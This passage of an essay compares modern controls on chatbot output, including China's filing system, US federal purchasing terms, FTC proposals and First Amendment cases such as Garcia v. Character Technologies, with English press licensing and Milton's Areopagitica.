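A market can be concentrated even when many chatbots have been approved. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, according to *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026). If each person had used only one service, and the users had been spread evenly, each of the 748 filed services would have had about 800,000 users.

A few chatbots have a large share of the users in China. Three of the biggest, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, belong to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. These companies already ran some of China's most popular video, shopping and messaging apps, so they could promote a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people at little cost. They also had the money and data centres to offer it free. A few companies also lead the chatbot market in the United States, which has no filing requirement. This suggests that concentration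 has causes other than approval rules.

DeepSeek's success is further evidence against the claim that filing keeps newcomers out. The company was founded in 2023, had no popular app to build on, and became one of China's best-known chatbot providers in early 2025. Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes Kimi, also dates from 2023. Both publish open-weight models that developers in other countries use without needing Chinese approval. A Chinese start-up can therefore build a reputation and earn money abroad even if filing delays it in China. These two companies are unusually successful, though, so we can learn little from them about the smaller ones that never launched.

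The rules may give more protection to Chinese companies as a group. Apple had to use a Chinese company's model for its approved service in China, and Chinese app stores have removed apps that offered access to ChatGPT. The English ban on imported books similarly helped domestic printers. But filing is only one of several barriers to foreign models. The internet controls that keep out many foreign services are older than the chatbot rules, and some American providers have chosen not to offer their models in China.

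The AI industry's geography also resembles that of the English book trade. Shanghai alone had registered 211 generative AI services by August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). Large cities attract engineers and investors even though no law confines the industry to them, just as London kept most book printing after 1695.

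### Small vendors in the United States

Preparing the documents that US agencies must request under M-26-04 is also a fixed cost. Large developers already publish most of them, but a small company that trains its own model may have to write them for its first federal bid. A company that resells a large developer's model can pass on the developer's documents. If an agency asks for more, such as bias tests or details of post-training, the reseller needs the developer to answer. A small firm that downloaded an open-weight model and adapted it may have nobody to ask.

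The final contract clause from the General Services Administration treats small vendors better in one respect, because its cap on removal costs shrinks with the size of the order. But the government's right to suspend a model at any time is harder on small firms. A company whose only important customer is a federal agency could suddenly lose most of its income, whereas Google or Microsoft would lose a small part of theirs. It is too early to know whether the clause will lead small vendors to stop bidding.

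### Who asks for content rules

Most of the companies that have taken a public position in the American disputes over content rules have opposed the rules, though established chatbot companies should be lobbying for them if they protected incumbents as well as the 1662 Act did. Palantir and a coalition of contractors objected to the duty of neutrality in federal contracts, and xAI sued over Colorado's law. Most of the think tanks and advocacy groups that commented on the Federal Trade Commission's accuracy proposal also opposed it, though America First Legal supported it.

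The difference is probably in what the state offers. In return for helping with censorship, the Stationers' Company got ownership of books and protection from competitors. An American provider that accepted a content mandate would risk penalties for its chatbot's answers and get no monopoly. Large companies have a better reason to want one federal law instead of many state laws, since each law adds legal costs. But a single law would also help small companies, which can least afford lawyers for fifty states.

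In China, established firms work more closely with the regulator, and several of them, including Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the national standard. Companies that help write a test learn early what it will contain, and they can steer it towards methods they already use. Their participation does not prove that they wanted to keep others out, and a small company with funding can meet the minimum requirements they helped set.

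## How far the comparison with press licensing holds

The Commons refused to renew press licensing in 1695 mainly because of its effects on the book trade. The best-known attack on the principle of licensing came half a century earlier, in 1644, when John Milton asked Parliament in *Areopagitica* to give up the licensing rule it had adopted the year before. He published the pamphlet without a licence. According to Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica*, church authorities had already stopped him from getting one for an essay in favour of divorce.

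### Milton's arguments, applied to chatbots

Milton begins *Areopagitica* with the history of censorship. He argues that magistrates in Athens and Rome punished blasphemous or libellous books after they appeared and ignored the rest. The Catholic Church later banned more and more books, until nobody could print anything without approval from "two or three glutton friars". England's bishops imitated the friars, and Parliament was now imitating the bishops. Milton accepts that bad men can invent something good, so he asks Parliament only to regard licensing with suspicion until he has examined it.

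This argument suited a Parliament at odds with the bishops, but it is not much use against chatbot rules. The FTC's proposal has a respectable origin in consumer protection law, but it could still be a mistake.

Milton's argument about the censors applies much better to rules on language models. He thought a licenser needed exceptional learning and judgment, and that nobody with those qualities would agree to spend his days reading bad manuscripts. Parliament would therefore end up with licensers who were "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". Even a wise licenser would do harm, because his job was to approve only "what is vulgarly received already", meaning what most people already believed.

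Software can now do much of the tedious reading that licensing required, but people still have to decide which answers are acceptable. China's national standard measures accuracy partly by "mainstream perception", which is almost exactly the test Milton complained about. Such a test can count a true answer as wrong. Milton had visited Galileo while the Inquisition was holding him prisoner for his astronomy, and a chatbot built to the Chinese standard in 1633 would probably have told its users that the sun went round the earth.

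Milton also thought licensing could not work. A royalist paper attacking Parliament still circulated in London every week. To stop such publications, Parliament would have to list every banned book already in print, hold back imports until somebody had read them, and cut the bad parts out of good books. Even then, ideas would spread in other ways. Twenty licensers could not inspect the lutes and guitars in every house, which would have to be "licensed what they may say", or supervise the conversation of the young.

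Milton described the supervision of conversation as an absurd extension of licensing. Chatbots make it possible, because hundreds of millions of people now talk to systems run by a few companies, and a filter can check every message. His claim that licensing must fail is therefore weaker against a rule for large chatbot providers than it was against the Licensing Order of 1643.

He also borrowed Francis Bacon's remark that readers suspect "a certain spark of truth" in any forbidden work. A chatbot can raise the same suspicion by refusing to answer, but not by giving a fluent answer that omits facts.

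Milton also complained that licensing harmed learning by treating scholars like schoolboys. An author who thought of improvements, perhaps a dozen times, while his book was being printed had to go back to the same licenser each time or publish a worse book. Chinese chatbot providers face a similar problem because they need a new safety assessment after every "important" update. The insult to authors matters less for chatbots, since nobody spent years writing a particular answer.

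Milton's argument that licensing harms readers also applies to language models. He describes a rich man who finds religion too complicated and hands it over to a clergyman. The man feeds and lodges him, so that "his religion comes home at night, prays, is liberally supped" and goes out again in the morning. Milton calls anyone who believes even true things only because his pastor tells him to "a heretic in the truth". People who take their opinions from a chatbot do much the same, whether or not a government has approved it. Government approval makes this worse, because every chatbot on the market then gives similar answers on the subjects that officials care about.

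Milton's most famous argument is that truth doesn't need a licenser to protect it. "Let her and Falsehood grapple", he wrote, since nobody had ever known truth to lose in a "free and open encounter". Solomon, in *History Speaks*, calls this the classic argument that the truth will emerge in the marketplace of ideas. This prediction is doubtful, because a falsehood can prevail if it is repeated often in a model's training text, as Waight and colleagues' findings about state news suggest.

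Milton expected truth to beat falsehood in an open contest, but chatbots often answer in private. He thought an author who published openly was less dangerous than one who spread his views "privily from house to house", because critics can read a book and answer it. Critics can't answer a chatbot's reply that only one user has seen, which supports the regulators' worry about hidden slants. But Milton's reasoning favours making chatbots' instructions and answers public over having officials approve them.

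Milton also argued that new truths look strange at first, so once officials start banning ideas, nothing is "more likely to be prohibited than truth itself". This argument holds even if truth often loses to falsehood in open debate. It is a good reason to distrust any rule that measures a model's accuracy against accepted opinion.

### What Milton would still have banned

Milton's tolerance had narrow limits. "I mean not tolerated popery, and open superstition", he wrote, and he thought no law could permit what was "impious or evil absolutely". He was mainly defending disagreement among Protestants. He also praised an earlier order that made printers register their names. If a book appeared without a registered name and proved "mischievous and libellous", he recommended "the fire and the executioner", probably meaning that the hangman should burn it. In 1651 he himself became the licenser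 of a government newspaper.

He therefore opposed approval in advance but accepted harsh punishment after publication, as Blackstone did a century later. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be a rule requiring providers to identify themselves and answer for unlawful output after it appears. But his reasons support more tolerance than he allowed. Licensers who make mistakes about Protestant doctrine can also make them about Catholic doctrine, and so can a judge who condemns a published book, though by then readers have had a chance to see it.

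Milton also thought that adults could put even bad books to good use, but he did not trust "children and childish men" to do so. He wanted others to persuade them to avoid such books, since no licenser could force them to. Rules for minors who use companion chatbots rest on the same distinction, and software makes such rules easier to enforce than they would have been in 1644.

### A finished book and an answer on request

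A Chinese provider can pass the regulator's sample test and still be punished for an answer that no official had seen. A licence did not always protect an author either. William Prynne had one for *Histriomastix*, an attack on stage plays, but in 1634 the Star Chamber still fined him £5,000 and had his ears cropped. However, a licenser had been able to read the words for which Prynne was punished.

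Sampling also makes an official's decision harder to challenge. An author can show a judge the page that the licenser rejected, and the judge can read it. A provider whose model fails a test has to defend how the model tends to respond, and its next response may be different.

A book usually has an author who cares about it. In John Toland's story about *Paradise Lost*, Milton keeps the lines about the eclipse despite the licenser's objection. A language model provider has little reason to defend one answer among millions so stubbornly.

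A chatbot user asks a question and gets a private reply, so a rule about the reply restricts something closer to reading or asking a librarian than to publishing. American law gives private reading special protection. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state has no business telling a man alone at home what books he may read. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) admits that the case is partly about privacy in the home, but he thinks people should be free to use a language model there too.

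The authorities can also learn more about readers when answers are private. A Chinese model provider must watch for users who break the law and report them, whereas an English licenser did not find out who had bought a book.

The 1662 Act required printers to put the licence at the front of the book, and Chinese providers must likewise display the filed model's name and number. Milton imagined a reader who threw a book away on seeing its licence, because he did not want a teacher who needed a supervisor. A sceptical user can take a filing number as a similar warning, but cannot tell from it which answers the company changed to get approval.

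### Rules that dictate the answer

English licensers mostly refused books or cut passages, and an author who disliked the cuts could choose not to publish. The Act also required some words, such as the licence and the printer's name, which resemble modern disclosures, but it did not make printers publish books in praise of the king.

Licensing could keep opinions out of print, but a content mandate can also require them. A Chinese provider has to answer nearly all of the permitted questions in its test, including some about the political system, so it cannot avoid the subject as an author submitting a manuscript to a licensor could. Barthold illustrates the difference with a library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where old books on politics disappear from the shelves and new histories replace them. He adds that a government could rewrite a model "quickly, silently, and at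 scale".

The comparison with licensing understates the danger of rules that require a model to give an official answer, because users are less likely to notice an official answer than a missing one, but it greatly overstates the danger of requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is not human.

### Secret presses and downloaded models

Open-weight models resemble the secret presses of the seventeenth century because people can use both without officials knowing. A user in a country with strict rules may also be able to download a model from abroad, much as English Catholics read books from Antwerp.

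Copies of a model are much harder to suppress than a press. A press was a large machine that needed type, paper and trained workers, and searchers could find it and break it up. A model is a file, which anyone can duplicate at almost no cost. When Google removed Gemma from one website, for example, the copies in other applications remained. However, the largest models need expensive computers, so most people use them through a hosting company, which officials can regulate much as they regulated printing houses.

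A government that wanted to copy the 1662 Act's rules for press-makers could require people to register powerful chips, or control the websites that distribute model weights. The Commons objected that smiths could not know what their ironwork was for, and the same objection would apply to chips, which are also used for video games and medical research.

A secret printer also chose what to print, usually something a licenser would have refused, whereas someone who downloads a model gets its developer's choices. In Frank's tests, a downloadable version of Alibaba's Qwen gave the official framing in most of its answers about sensitive Chinese subjects. A skilled user can retrain such a model, but most people will not.

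The developers of open-weight models are also easy to find, unlike secret printers, who left their names off their books. Google, for example, released Gemma under its own name. If a law made developers responsible for every later use of their models, they would most likely release fewer, and would withhold many that nobody would have misused.

### The limits that companies already set

Every provider decides what its model refuses and how it describes disputed subjects, and a few providers' models answer most people's questions. Milton objected to similar concentration in printing, warning that rulers would be misled sooner if it fell into "the power of a few". He also suspected that booksellers with monopolies had lobbied for the 1643 Order.

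Some people conclude that the public should help decide what chatbots may say. The staff who write a company's guidelines are unelected, and users cannot go to court if a chatbot refuses a reasonable question. Wachter and colleagues want providers to make these choices through open, democratic processes.

Others think a government would be one more censor. Barthold calls laws that try to balance the views people encounter "media socialism", and cites the U.S. Supreme Court's position that government may not restrict some speakers to give others a greater relative voice. Competition among chatbots also supports this view. In the Oversight Board's test, some models refused often and others never did, so a user refused by one chatbot could try another, but a government rule would apply to all of them.

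Competition helps less if all the large models have learned the same slant from similar training text. But if officials chose the answers, their slant would also reach every user.

### Whether a model's answers are protected speech

In the United States, much of the comparison depends on whether the First Amendment covers a model's answers, which courts have not settled. If it does not, the government could set up a filing system like China's without meeting the conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case.

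Barthold makes the fullest case for protection. He wrote it for TechFreedom, a think tank, and has since joined NetChoice, the industry group that brought the 2024 social media case he relies on. His main argument rests on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office would not deliver a Chinese magazine, which the law treated as communist propaganda, until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressee's rights. Barthold concludes that Americans may read what they like, whatever its source.

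*Smith v. California* (1959) supports an objection to rules that restrict only a language model's provider. Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would then stock fewer books, including fewer lawful ones, and the public would lose access to them. A provider that faces vague duties would also limit what it offers.

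In both cases, a person had written the text. Barthold replied to this objection at a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in September. He pointed out that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him. The example shows that speech can be protected even if the speaker has no rights, but Aristotle was still a speaker, so it doesn't settle whether speech with no speaker can be protected. Barthold's stronger point is that a state that controls what people read has the same power over them whether a person or a machine produced the text.

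He also argues that providers act as editors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Court described a platform's choices about what to include in its feed as expressive, though he acknowledges that this part of the opinion was not strictly necessary to the ruling. A developer likewise selects training text, sets objectives and writes guardrails. When Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, people blamed Google because they understood that Google controlled the result.

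Barthold thinks it does not matter that nobody at Google chose each picture. He points out that the organisers of a parade do not edit every banner, and that Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. He would still let the government regulate a provider's cybersecurity and use of data, and ban the use of AI for racial discrimination in hiring. He thinks the executive order on federal purchasing "just might be constitutional", since a government can control its own speech.

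A newspaper has an editor's rights and can also be sued for what it prints. A provider that makes the editorial argument, calling its model's answers its own expression, will find it harder to deny responsibility for a false accusation in one of them.

Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, took a more limited view at the same panel. She agreed that officials will want to control which viewpoints people encounter, and considers this probably the largest free-speech danger. But she thinks that some of developers' design decisions are expressive while "a lot of them are not", and that courts will have to sort one from the other. A court taking this approach might protect a developer's guidelines for describing a war but let a state regulate a feature designed to keep lonely users online longer. Her approach is harder to apply than Barthold's, but it avoids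 treating every design decision as an opinion.

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology put users' rights first and said the First Amendment has never been absolute. EFF, which filed a brief with her organisation in a Florida case, warns that without any protection the government might ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar argument that officials could limit chatbots to answers recognising only two genders.

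Critics of protection stress that a model doesn't mean anything by its words. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* relies on a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who described a language model as stitching together word sequences from its training text "without any reference to meaning". This is a reason to deny that the model itself is a speaker, as Barthold and Ruane do, but it doesn't answer the argument about the reader.

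### *Garcia* and the cases after it

In the Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot on the company's platform that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. It compared the chatbot to characters in video games, which courts already protect.

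Garcia replied that output is speech only if it reflects a human being's intent to convey a message. Her lawyers cited a 1983 decision about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear him talk and challenged the city of Augusta's demand for a business licence. The judges doubted that a cat had free-speech rights and joked that if he did, Blackie could "clearly speak for himself", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company called the precedent "misplaced".

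On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), she objected that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Resembling a protected medium was not enough. She asked whether the output was itself expressive, and drew on Justice Barrett's question about whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool does the sorting.

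Judge Conway's ruling was narrower than critics sometimes suggest. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, so she left the question open. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But a right to receive speech applies only if what users receive is speech, so the argument about readers still depends on whether the output is speech.

No appeals court reviewed the order. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at that stage, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the case later settled. *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, describes the settlement as part of a package covering similar suits in several states.

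FIRE, a free-speech group that had asked for an early appeal, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on a new medium can set the default for decades. For example, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1915 that films fell outside free-speech protection and did not reverse itself until 1952, which helps explain why Maryland had a board of film censors.

Later rulings have addressed related questions. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reasoning that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and so not the company's speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that a company's recommendations deserve the same protection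 as its decisions to remove posts. A state could extend the mirror argument to chatbots, which also respond to their users, but chatbots write new text, much of which reflects the developer's choices as well as the user's.

xAI is challenging a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for turning a real person's photograph into a sexual image. On September 4, 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. He did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The company had waited almost three months to sue, and he thought that if it had really feared serious harm it would have acted sooner, in a passage quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal appeals court has also put the ban on hold, as CBS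 News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports, and it is unclear whether that pause is still in force.

A suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University may lead courts to consider chatbot text again. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. Even if a court finds that chatbot text is generally protected, advice on carrying out a killing has a much weaker claim to protection than an opinion about a president, so a ruling against OpenAI in this case would not necessarily let a government dictate political answers.

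### The controls compared

Among the modern controls, China's filing system is closest to the Licensing Act of 1662, because officials decide before the public sees anything and the provider has no clear way to take the decision to a judge. Official pressure formally differs most from the Act, but its standards are also vague. The other controls allow more court involvement.

| Control | Timing | Who decides | Standard | Appeal | Penalty |
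|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing Act of 1662 | Before printing | A licenser | Nothing against the faith, the Church, the government or "good manners" | None | Ban from the trade, fine, prison |
| Chinese filing | Before release, with duties afterwards | Provincial office, then national regulator | Article 4 and the national standard | None in the local guide | No launch; later, correction or suspension |
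| US purchasing conditions | Before and during a contract | The federal agency | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | Contract dispute or bid protest | Suspension, termination, capped removal costs |
| Official pressure | Usually after an answer | Any official with influence | Whatever the official objects to | Lawsuit over coercion | None formally; investigation or lost business |
| FTC accuracy proposal | After release | The FTC, then a court | Whether reasonable users would be misled | Courts | Order to change the practice |
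| New York's AI companion notice | During the conversation | Attorney general, then a court | Whether the notice appeared | Courts | Up to $15,000 a day |
| US defamation law | After someone sees the statement | Judge, often with a jury | False, damaging and at fault | Higher court | Damages |
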